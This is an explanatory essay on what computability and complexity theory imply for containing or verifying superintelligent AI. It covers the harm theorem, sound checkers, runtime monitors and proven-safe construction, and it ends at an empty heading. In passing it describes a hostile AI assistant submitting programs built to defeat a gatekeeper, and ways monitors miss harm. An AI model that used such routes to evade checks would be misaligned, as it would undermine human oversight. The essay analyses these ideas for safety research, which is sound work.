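# What computability and complexity theory say a superintelligent system could not know, predict or verify

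## Undecidable problems, hard problems and how to read a limit

Computability theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, studies which questions a computer can answer at all. Computational complexity theory, which grew out of it in the 1960s, studies how much time and memory the answers require. The most famous results in both fields are proofs that no program can do a certain job, or that none can do it quickly.

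These results apply to artificial intelligence because they hold for every computer, however capable. A superintelligent system, meaning a computer system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, would still run programs, so it could not compute what no program can compute. The limits restrict people who want to check such a system before switching it on, and they restrict the system itself when it tries to predict another agent or verify a successor it has built. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that the theory of computation rules out total containment of a superintelligence even in principle. Whether such conclusions follow depends on exactly what the theorems state, which is often narrower than their reputation suggests.

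### Programs and the questions people ask about them

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without using judgement. To prove something about all programs, mathematicians need one precise definition of the machine, and they usually still use the one that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing started from a person calculating with pencil and paper. He replaced the paper with a tape of squares, each with room for one symbol, and the person's states of mind with a finite number of internal conditions. The machine looks at one square at a time. The symbol on that square and the machine's current condition determine the next step, in which the machine may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition.

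The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines, simple as they are, can carry out every step-by-step procedure. It has not been proved, but nobody has found a counterexample. Turing admitted that any argument for it must in the end appeal to intuition. His own argument was that a person can take in only so many symbols at a glance and has only so many distinguishable states of mind. He also sketched a proof that his definition of computability agrees with a very different one by the American logician Alonzo Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* concludes that if a physical computer is a finite version of a Turing machine, then no computer people could ever build can compute what Turing machines cannot.

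Turing also showed how to write the full description of any machine as a single whole number, so one program can take another as input. He used this to design a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and produces the same results as that machine. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers are universal machines, which is why one device can run any software. Treating programs as data also lets people write programs that examine other programs, such as virus scanners and safety checkers.

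A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about each member of an infinite set of inputs, for example "is this whole number prime?" An algorithm decides the problem if, for every input, it stops after finitely many steps with the right answer. The problem is undecidable if no single algorithm can do this for every input. The term never applies to a single case. "Does this particular program ever stop?" has a yes-or-no answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

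### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. If the program does stop, anyone can confirm this by running it. But while it is still running, an observer cannot tell whether it will run forever or just needs another hour. The question can be hard even for a few lines of code. For example, a short program can go through all positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and all exponents *n* above 2, and stop if it finds *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Nobody knew whether that program would stop until Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat wrote the claim down.

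No algorithm solves the halting problem for all programs. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the standard argument in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*

1. Suppose someone has a perfect predictor, H. For any program and any input, H finishes its work and outputs either "halts" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Build a new program, q, with H as one of its parts. The input to q is the text of some program p. The first thing q does is to call H and find out whether p halts when p receives its own text as input.
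3. If H outputs "halts", q enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", q stops at once.
4. Now run q on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, q loops forever, and H was wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", q stops at once, and H was wrong again.
5. So H fails on q, which contradicts the first step. A perfect predictor cannot exist.

The argument does not depend on how H works. H could be a table of rules, a neural network or a superintelligent system; as long as it is a program, someone can build a q on which it fails. Patching H with a special entry for q doesn't help, because the patched predictor is a new program, and someone can build a new q for it.

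A predictor can avoid error only by sometimes giving no answer. Suppose H never errs but may run forever without giving an output. Then H never gives an output on q, since either output would be false. Because q waits for that output, it never halts. Anyone who trusts that H never errs can work out that q does not halt, which H cannot report.

Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor the argument above in Turing's 1936 paper, which popular accounts credit with this proof. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it prints infinitely many digits, or whether it ever prints a given symbol. The self-referential argument appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give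 Turing qualified credit, partly because his printing problem and the halting problem are easily translated into each other.

Such a translation is called a reduction, and most undecidability proofs use one. Given any program p and input x, we can change p so that it uses some other symbol wherever it would have printed a 0, and then prints a 0 just before it stops. Run on x, the new program prints a 0 if and only if p halts on x. An algorithm that could decide whether a program ever prints a 0 could therefore decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. To show that a new problem is undecidable, one must translate a known undecidable problem into the new one. The argument that no algorithm can decide whether a program will harm people is a reduction of this kind.

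### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, the American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input and on which inputs it never stops. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

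The proof is a short reduction. For a property of this kind, we can assume that a program that never halts on any input lacks it; otherwise, the same argument works with the opposite property. We choose a program g that has the property. For any program p and input x, we build a program r that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then behaves like g. If p halts on x, r gives the same outputs as g, so it has the property. If p doesn't halt on x, r never gets past running p, so it lacks the property. We could therefore use an algorithm that detects the property in r to decide whether p halts on x.

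Many questions about programs fall outside Rice's theorem. We can find out whether a program contains more than a thousand instructions by counting them, and whether it stops within a million steps on input 7 by running it for that long. Neither question concerns what the program computes, since a programmer can make a program longer or slower without changing its answers. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore describe the theorem too broadly when they say it covers "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine. Questions about how a program arrives at its outputs also fall outside the theorem. Some of these are still undecidable, such as whether a program ever reaches a given line of its code, but each needs its own proof by reduction.

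The theorem also concerns all programs in a language that can express everything a Turing machine can do. For a narrower class of programs, halting may be easy to decide. For example, if a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, every program in it halts, so its halting problem is trivial.

### Gödel's theorems

No algorithm can settle every question about programs, and neither can mathematical proof. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check whether a given text is a valid proof. The theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such theories in 1931.

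Every consistent formal theory that includes the basic arithmetic of whole numbers leaves some statement of arithmetic neither proved nor disproved. This is the first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936. The second incompleteness theorem applies to theories with a little more arithmetic, including proof by induction. If such a theory is consistent, it does not prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency.

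Turing observed that a machine can generate all the provable formulas of a formal system. Suppose such a system proved only true statements about which programs halt, and settled every case. We could then find out whether program p halts on input x by generating theorems until either "p halts on x" or "p does not halt on x" appeared. That would solve the halting problem, so no such system can exist. Therefore, for any formal system that proves only true statements about halting, some program runs forever without the system being able to prove it.

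Both theorems are relative to a theory, so a statement that one theory can neither prove nor disprove may have an easy proof in a stronger one. For instance, standard set theory proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but it does not prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which is closely related to the second incompleteness theorem, matters when one system has to rely on the proofs of another that reasons in the same way.

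### Sound checkers and complete checkers

People who want assurance about a program usually write down a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and use a checker that accepts or rejects programs against it. A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the specification. It is complete if it accepts every program that meets it. (This is a different use of the word from Gödel's, where a complete theory is one that settles every statement.)

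Rice's theorem shows that no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete for a specification about what programs compute, unless every program meets the specification or none does. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete. Where safety is at stake, designers generally keep soundness and accept that the checker will reject some good programs. For example, a checker could ensure that programs never divide by zero by accepting only those in which every divisor is a nonzero constant. It would be sound, but it would wrongly reject a program that divides by *x*² + 1, which is never zero for real *x*. A more sophisticated sound checker would accept that program but wrongly reject another. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker, but it does not limit how many useful programs a sound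 one can accept.

### Problems that are solvable but too costly

An obvious objection to the results so far is that they assume Turing machines with unlimited tape, which real computers lack. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for any actual computer by checking whether it halts within 2ⁿ steps.

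The objection is correct but has little practical use. For a machine with 300 bits of memory, far less than a pocket calculator has, 2ⁿ is greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A problem like this is called intractable, meaning that it is solvable in principle but the resources needed grow too fast for solving it to be practical.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the computing resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, *n*. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, and exponential if it behaves like 2ⁿ. For an input of length 100, a computer running a billion steps a second would finish *n*³ steps in a millisecond, but 2ⁿ steps would take it about forty trillion years. The discussion below uses six classes of decision problem.

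| Class | Which questions belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can answer them in polynomial time | Is there a route between these two towns on this road map? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Does this social network contain *k* people who are all friends with one another? |
| coNP | Every "no" has a short proof of that kind | Is this logical formula true whatever values its variables take? |
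| PSPACE | A program can answer them with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the player to move force a win from this position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size? |
| EXPTIME | A program can answer them in exponential time | Can White force a win from this chess position, on a board of any size? |
| EXPSPACE | A program can answer them with exponential memory | Do these two text-search patterns match exactly the same texts, if patterns may use a shorthand for "this pattern twice in a row"? |

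Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains NP with an example about friendship in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. A manager at Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is trivial. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups, and there are far too many to try. Tens of thousands of other problems, in scheduling, routing, logic and elsewhere, are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. These problems are called NP-complete.

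Safety claims often have the form of problems in the class coNP. One bad input is enough to refute the claim "no input makes this system fail", but confirming it may require checking every input.

Each class in the table is contained in the ones below it, except that neither NP nor coNP is known to contain the other. The larger class is known to contain more problems in only a few cases. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME and that PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE. The proofs adapt the halting argument by adding a limit on time or memory. In the time version, a program D takes the text of a program p, of length *n*, runs p on that text for up to 2ⁿ steps, and gives the opposite of p's answer. This takes roughly exponential time. No polynomial-time program can match D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own text, lengthened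 with blanks if necessary so that the program finishes within 2ⁿ steps. The memory version works the same way.

Every problem in EXPTIME translates into the chess question in the table, provided that the rules do not end long games in a draw. Together with these separations, this means that no program can answer that question in polynomial time for boards of every size.

Much less is certain about the classes between P and EXPTIME. At least one class in the chain must be strictly larger than the one before it, but no one has shown which. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, October 2026), Fortnow still described it as a belief that PSPACE differs from NEXP, a class at least as large as EXPTIME. The field's best-known question, whether P equals NP, remains open in December 2026, after a year in which AI systems proved several other famous conjectures in complexity theory. Fortnow is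 convinced that the two classes differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% and thinks a proof could come tomorrow or much later.

### Four questions to ask of any limit

People who claim that "no AI could ever" do something, or that "nobody will be able to verify" something, often conflate these results. Four questions help distinguish the results.

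1. Does the limit concern all programs, or one? The halting problem is undecidable, yet anybody can see that a program which prints "hello" and ends will halt. Turing made a similar point about a sequence of digits that no machine can compute: for all he knew, people could work out any given number of its digits, but they would need a new method every so often. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow sets Rice's theorem beside the fact that programmers mostly knew how their well-designed programs worked. He adds that nobody can say the same of neural networks. That difference comes from how people make the two kinds of program, and Rice's theorem holds equally for both.

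2. Does it rule out exact answers only, or also answers with some error? Finding the most valuable set of items that fits in a knapsack is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, but a fast algorithm gets within 1% of the best value. Other problems resist even this. In Vertex Cover, the task is to find the smallest group of people that includes at least one member of every pair of friends. A simple method finds a group at most twice as large as necessary. To guarantee any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, as an OpenAI model proved in one of the papers in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

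3. Is it about the worst case or the typical one? Planning the shortest tour through a list of cities is NP-complete when put as a yes-or-no question (is there a tour shorter than this?), yet Fortnow points out that current software often solves practical instances, or comes close. A proof of worst-case hardness shows only that some inputs defeat any fast method. Cryptography needs much more, because a code is worthless if only a few rare keys are hard to break.

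4. Does it hold outright, or does it rest on an assumption? The limit on chess is a theorem with no strings attached, whereas the limit on finding large groups of mutual friends is a conditional result, which holds only if P ≠ NP. Assumptions of this sort can fail. Many results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, until Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it. A failed assumption need not make anything faster in practice, though. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined a similar algorithm that OpenAI announced at the same time, and calculated that on any input small enough for a computer to store, it does nothing better than try every possibility.

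## Deciding in advance whether any given program will do harm

Alfonseca and colleagues begin with a best case, in which a superintelligent system is sealed off so well that it can hurt nobody while experts test it to decide whether to let it out. To be certain of being right in every such case, the experts would need a checker that reads any program and its input and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no such checker can exist. The proof is short and correct, but it settles less about real systems than the paper's title suggests, and some computer security methods prevent harm without such a checker.

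### The harm theorem

The paper divides containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, which for a superintelligent system would be the state of the world. It returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" if not. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the program if the result is "true" and lets it run otherwise. Control is easy to write given Harm, so containment depends on whether Harm can exist.

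To show that it cannot, Alfonseca and colleagues write a program called HaltHarm, which takes as input any Turing machine T and any input I for that machine. It has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step hurts nobody, because a Turing machine only writes symbols on its own tape. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if the first one ends, so it harms people if and only if T halts on I. Anyone who had Harm could apply it to HaltHarm, with T and I as the input, and learn whether T halts on I. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

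The proof does not depend on how harm is defined. If step 2 printed a swear word instead, the same argument would show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print one. The proof does not involve intelligence either, since HaltHarm is a two-line program. To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system's program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, because the program and the world it deals with are arbitrarily complex. They also assume that its programming language contains the HarmHumans() operation. They conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can perform the function of Control in every case.

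This conclusion needs the stronger assumption that the system lets the outcome of an arbitrary computation trigger a harmful act. Being able to run arbitrary computations is not enough. A system might run any program a user gives it, in an isolated part of its memory, and then display the output. It can simulate a universal machine, but if no path through its own code leads to HarmHumans(), it never performs that operation, and a checker that always outputs "false" for this system is always right. If the system also obeys requests such as "run this program, and if it ever finishes, harm somebody", no algorithm can decide, for every request of that form, whether harm will follow.

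### The error rate and the headlines

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people handle other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate answers. They write that the best case for containment is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

Whether an error rate can be guaranteed depends on what the rate measures. For a checker that makes some of its choices by flipping coins, it could be the chance of a mistake on each program. Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that coin flips do not help. If a randomised checker were right with probability at least two thirds on every program, an ordinary program could work through the possible coin flips until one verdict had more than half the total probability. That verdict would always be correct, so the ordinary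 program would never make a mistake, which the theorem rules out.

The rate could instead be the share of programs that the checker misjudges. That share can be small, but it depends on which programs the checker is given. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat a checker, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". For random programs, watching a short stretch of the run was usually enough to judge correctly. But someone who knows how the checker works can submit only programs that fool it.

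A single error rate also does not distinguish between letting a harmful program through and refusing a harmless one. A sound checker never lets a harmful program through, and the theorem does not rule out such a checker.

Little of this reached the public. The Max Planck Society, whose Berlin institute employed two of the authors, announced the paper in January 2021 with the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The press release called control "fundamentally impossible" and left out the error rate. The Next Web followed a day later with *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021). The argument was almost five years old by then. Motherboard had covered the 2016 preprint and told readers that a superintelligent AI would be impossible to contain. Alfonseca and colleagues had since strengthened their own wording, changing their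 description of the simulation that strict containment requires from "infeasible" in the preprint's abstract to "impossible" in the published version.

Synced (2021), an AI news site, reported that Alfonseca expects full control of human-level AI to be impossible too. The theorem supports this claim and the one about superintelligence equally, because it applies to all software regardless of ability. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion. They write that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day, confident that it won't. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligent system, but admit that computability theory cannot settle the question.

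The press release also repeated the paper's claim that people may not be able to tell when superintelligence has arrived. Alfonseca and colleagues derive this from Rice's theorem, which covers only properties of what a program computes. Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that intelligence probably also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even though its answers would have been just as good. If speed matters, Rice's theorem does not apply, and it remains unproven whether an algorithm could recognise intelligence. This objection does not affect the harm theorem, because its proof uses the halting problem directly.

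### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In February 2021 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the theorem but disputes its relevance. The theorem concerns a procedure that must work for every program, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and people have formally verified much larger programs, including an operating system. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

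CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligent system can run every program. Engineers could build the system so that it does not run arbitrary routines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to calculate for reasons.

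Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this in their discussion of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. They argue that it works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, as in train scheduling. A superintelligent system would be written in a language that can express every computation, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They think such systems would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

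The point about the language is weak, because a general language allows unpredictable programs without making every program unpredictable. CSER's one-line program could be written in the same language and would still be harmless.

The point about the world is stronger. Proving that a system which manages a power grid or orders medicines will hurt nobody requires an accurate account of the grid, the patients and everyone who reacts to the system. This would be true even if every program stopped within a second, so it has nothing to do with the halting problem. CSER largely agrees, saying that its argument does not make AI systems predictable in practice and that complex programs with unintended consequences are a great potential source of risk. CSER is right that the theorem leaves room for proving particular systems safe. Alfonseca and colleagues are also right to expect this to be very hard,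 but because of the difficulty of describing the world accurately rather than because of their theorem.

CSER's distinction is less reassuring when a checker's designers do not choose the programs it checks. Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, whether each may run. A hostile assistant could submit programs that are hard to judge, such as one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper that had to give a correct yes or no would have to settle the conjecture. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but Pérez-Acle still described the conjecture as open in November 2026.

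### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

A gatekeeper can also refuse to run the Goldbach program, as any sound checker does when its answer is "don't know". *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a checker for the rule that a program must eventually stop. The checker accepts only programs that stop within 100 steps, so it never accepts one that runs forever, but it wrongly rejects every program that stops later.

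Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, said in the press release that if the containment algorithm gives no answer, nobody can tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has stopped to contain the harmful AI, which makes it unusable. Keeping each program locked until the checker clears it also answers this worry, because nobody then needs to know which of the two has happened. The program's release may be delayed while people wait for an answer, but a deadline limits the wait.

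Every sound checker fails to accept infinitely many harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one of them, q, from the checker itself. The program q searches for evidence that the checker accepts q. If it finds any, it opens the safe; otherwise it does nothing. A sound checker cannot accept q, because q would then open the safe. So q never finds the evidence and never opens the safe, which makes it harmless even though the checker cannot accept it. At most, q is longer than the checker by a fixed number of symbols.

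As with the halting predictor, people who trust the checker know something it cannot report, in this case that q is harmless. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a general version of this result. An AI system that checks programs for harmful behaviour cannot be a human-level reasoner if it is accurate and people trust it to be accurate. "Human-level" here means matching people on every case, so failing to match them on one contrived program is enough to rule it out. The theorem gives no reason to think that the checker would do worse than people on programs anybody wants to run.

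Pérez-Acle makes the related point that a gatekeeper can do its job without classifying every program correctly, as long as it has a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. For instance, an office assistant might need to sort tables and draw charts, and a list of programs that use only a few approved operations could cover all of that work. The list would omit the q program, but the assistant would not need it. Such a list is easier to design if people restrict the programs they build.

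If every program must stop after a million steps, a gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe by running it for a million steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always get the same answer faster by reading the code. The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the verdict comes well before the time limit, the program still has time to make it false. A checker that always finishes well before the limit must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

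### Blocking the harmful step

If reading a program can be as slow as running it, one may as well run it under a monitor that stops it when its next step would break a rule. The monitor lets HaltHarm run T on I. If T never halts, HaltHarm never does anything harmful and there is nothing to block. If T halts, the next step is HarmHumans(), and the monitor ends the program before that step takes effect. This works without anyone knowing in advance whether T halts, and it works the same way for the Goldbach program, whether the conjecture is true or false.

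The monitor does not strictly solve the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues set, because their Control function has to disable a harmful program before it starts, and the monitor lets HaltHarm carry out its harmless first step. But it does achieve Control's purpose, since HarmHumans() never runs and programs that would never have called it run as usual. Hamlen and colleagues describe this as the general way monitors enforce undecidable policies. One such policy is that no program may write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. No algorithm can determine in advance which programs will obey this rule, but a monitor can block each attempt to break it.

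The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce. He showed that such a rule must meet three conditions:

1. Whether a run obeys the rule depends on that run alone, and not on what the program would have done in other circumstances.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

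Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. A safety property requires only that some specified bad thing never happens, which is narrower than the everyday idea of safety. An example is "Send no messages after reading a file." To enforce it, a monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file yet. Several monitors can supervise the same program, and together they enforce all their rules.

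A monitor may be unable to enforce a rule even if the rule meets all three conditions. The monitor must also see every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be protected from changes by the program, which could otherwise escape its control. Suppose nobody may wait more than ten seconds for access to a file. This rule meets the three conditions, but a monitor cannot enforce it because, as Schneider observes, stopping a program does not stop time from passing.

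### Harm that a monitor misses

HaltHarm is an easy case because its harmful step is an instruction called HarmHumans(), which real programs don't contain. Schneider warns that even for a rule as simple as "send no messages", whoever writes the rule has to identify every way the system could send one, and there may be many, some buried deep inside it. Ways of harming people are even harder to list, because the same email may be helpful or disastrous depending on who reads it and what they do next. A monitor that judged each email by its consequences would have to predict them, which is what Harm is supposed to do in Alfonseca and colleagues' argument.

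Some harm can't be detected by watching a single run. Whether a published report gives away a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different, so a rule against leaks fails Schneider's first condition. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on all messages after the program has read the secret, but that also blocks harmless messages. Hamlen and colleagues describe a less restrictive method for hiding the existence of a secret file. Before the program runs, a tool rewrites it so that every list of files it requests leaves that file out. The tool doesn't have to decide whether the program would have reacted to the file, because the change prevents any such reaction and doesn't affect a program that would have ignored the file.

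Harm can also come from a failure to act. The rule "every customer eventually gets an answer" fails the third condition, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later. In Schneider's example, a seller has received payment. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it cannot make the program deliver them. If a program keeps a patient's ventilator running, stopping the program may itself cause harm. Hamlen and colleagues state the general limit that a monitor cannot enforce a rule if the rule forbids every intervention available to the monitor.

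In other cases the monitor detects the violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program declares that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. If the first program then uses the resource again, two programs are using it at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the declaration, but first it would have to determine whether the program would ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem.

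Basin, Jugé and colleagues account for this difficulty in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Much of what follows from a program's output can only be observed. Once a system has sent instructions to a factory or advice to a doctor, its monitor can at best record what happens. To prevent the harm, the monitor must block an earlier step that it still controls, even though many harmless runs include the same step. In such cases the monitor, like a sound checker, stops some programs that would have done no harm.

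## Building a program whose safety can be proved

An engineer who writes a program together with a proof that it is safe has an easier task than someone who must judge other people's programs. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the engineer has to prove only one program safe and can design it to make the proof possible.

Consider a pump that gives a hospital patient a painkiller through a drip. The work has five steps:

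1. Write the specification. "The pump is safe" is too vague to prove, so the engineer writes something like "in any sixty minutes, the program orders at most ten units of the drug".
2. Restrict the program. The engineer chooses a language or a time limit that excludes behaviour which would make the proof hard.
3. Build it. This program keeps a list of recent doses, and before ordering another it checks that the hour's total would stay within ten units.
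4. Prove that it meets the specification. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step and implies the specification. Here the invariant is "the list contains every dose ordered in the last hour, and they add up to at most ten units".
5. Check the proof by machine. A proof checker reads the proof and accepts it only if every line follows from the axioms by the permitted rules.

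Invariants replace a search through all the states a program could be in. Suppose a machine has 300 bits of memory, and so 2³⁰⁰ possible states. The memory stores a number that starts at zero and grows by two at every step, returning to zero when the next value would not fit. Running the machine to confirm that the number is never odd would take about 10⁹⁰ steps. The proof takes one line, because zero is even and neither adding two nor returning to zero makes an even number odd.

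Because of the last step, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls proof writing one of the best uses of language models for this reason. If the model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

### Programs that always stop

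Some languages accept only programs that halt. Rocq and Lean, two systems for writing and checking proofs, normally require this of any function that appears in a proof. A function may call itself, for example, if each call works on a smaller piece of the input than the last, because the pieces must eventually run out.

Such a language can express nearly everything programmers need, but not its own interpreter, which would take the text of any program p in the language and an input x, and return p's output on x. If it could, we could write another program in the same language that runs p on p's own text and adds one to the result. Given its own text, this program would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns.

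An interpreter that stops after a fixed number of steps avoids the contradiction. In any language, adding a counter that ends the run after a million steps turns every program into one that halts, but the program may stop before it has finished its work. Linux applies a restriction of this kind to eBPF programs, which are small programs that users can load into its core. A checker accepts a program only if it can confirm that the program will stop and will use only the memory allotted to it.

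When a program comes from somebody else, the supplier can take on the task of finding a safety proof, which may be very hard. In proof-carrying code, which the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, the user publishes a safety rule and the supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The user's computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks that the proof does so. If someone has tampered with the program, either the proof fails this check or the altered program still obeys the rule.

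### An AI system made from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems this way in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025). They represent human values by a judge, a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" or "false". A system is aligned if the judge returns "true" for every input. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned, so they would start from a finite set of operations that people have proved to be aligned and permit only systems composed of those operations.

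Melo and colleagues' main example is a neural network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers of simple arithmetic and therefore always halts. If the input has L bits, one could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and use the judge to check each output. Since that is intractable, they prefer a filter. The judge checks each output as the network produces it, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. The filter works on any program that always halts, even if nobody understands how the program works. It requires an acceptable default for every input, which a ventilator or an aircraft in flight may not have. Somebody must also write the judge, which they consider the main practical difficulty.

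Running a language model in a loop can undo the guarantee. The model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers cap the length of each output. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and the cap does not limit the number of calls, so the agent may never halt. The judge has also considered only single outputs. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent, after a fixed number of rounds, into a final state that it cannot leave. They suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit, which is generous, since a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need two weeks to reach it. They would also allow only about 32 final states, so that specialists could study each one.

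Melo and colleagues write that forcing a program to halt makes alignment and other properties decidable, but this also requires a limit on the size of the input. Take any Turing machine T, and write a program that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and opens a safe if T has halted by then. This program stops on every input, and some input makes it open the safe if and only if T halts. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can decide whether some input leads to harm, even for programs that always halt. If inputs have a fixed length of L bits, the question becomes decidable, but answering it takes 2ᴸ trials unless someone finds a shortcut.

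The plan also requires parts that are safe separately to remain safe when combined. If two programs each halt, running one after the other also halts, because two finite runs make a longer finite run. But many safety properties are not preserved when parts are combined. If two pumps are each proved never to order more than ten units an hour, and nurses connect both to one patient, the patient can receive twenty units an hour. A component that reads private files but never sends messages and one that sends whatever text it receives but cannot read files are each harmless alone, but together they can leak the files.

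Engineers handle this by proving that each component meets a contract, which states what it assumes about the components around it and what it guarantees in return. They then prove that each assumption follows from the other components' guarantees. For the two pumps, the contract would have to mention a shared limit, and the programs would need a way to keep to it. Melo and colleagues require their operations to preserve the property as well as have it, so their construction is logically sound. But its usefulness depends on which properties people can find operations to preserve. Such operations are easy to find for halting or for keeping a number between 0 and 1, but not for a property like "does not mislead the user".

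The agent's environment can also supply the loop that its program lacks. If someone restarts the agent every morning and it can read the notes it left the day before, the proof covers each day's run but not what the agent does over a year.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

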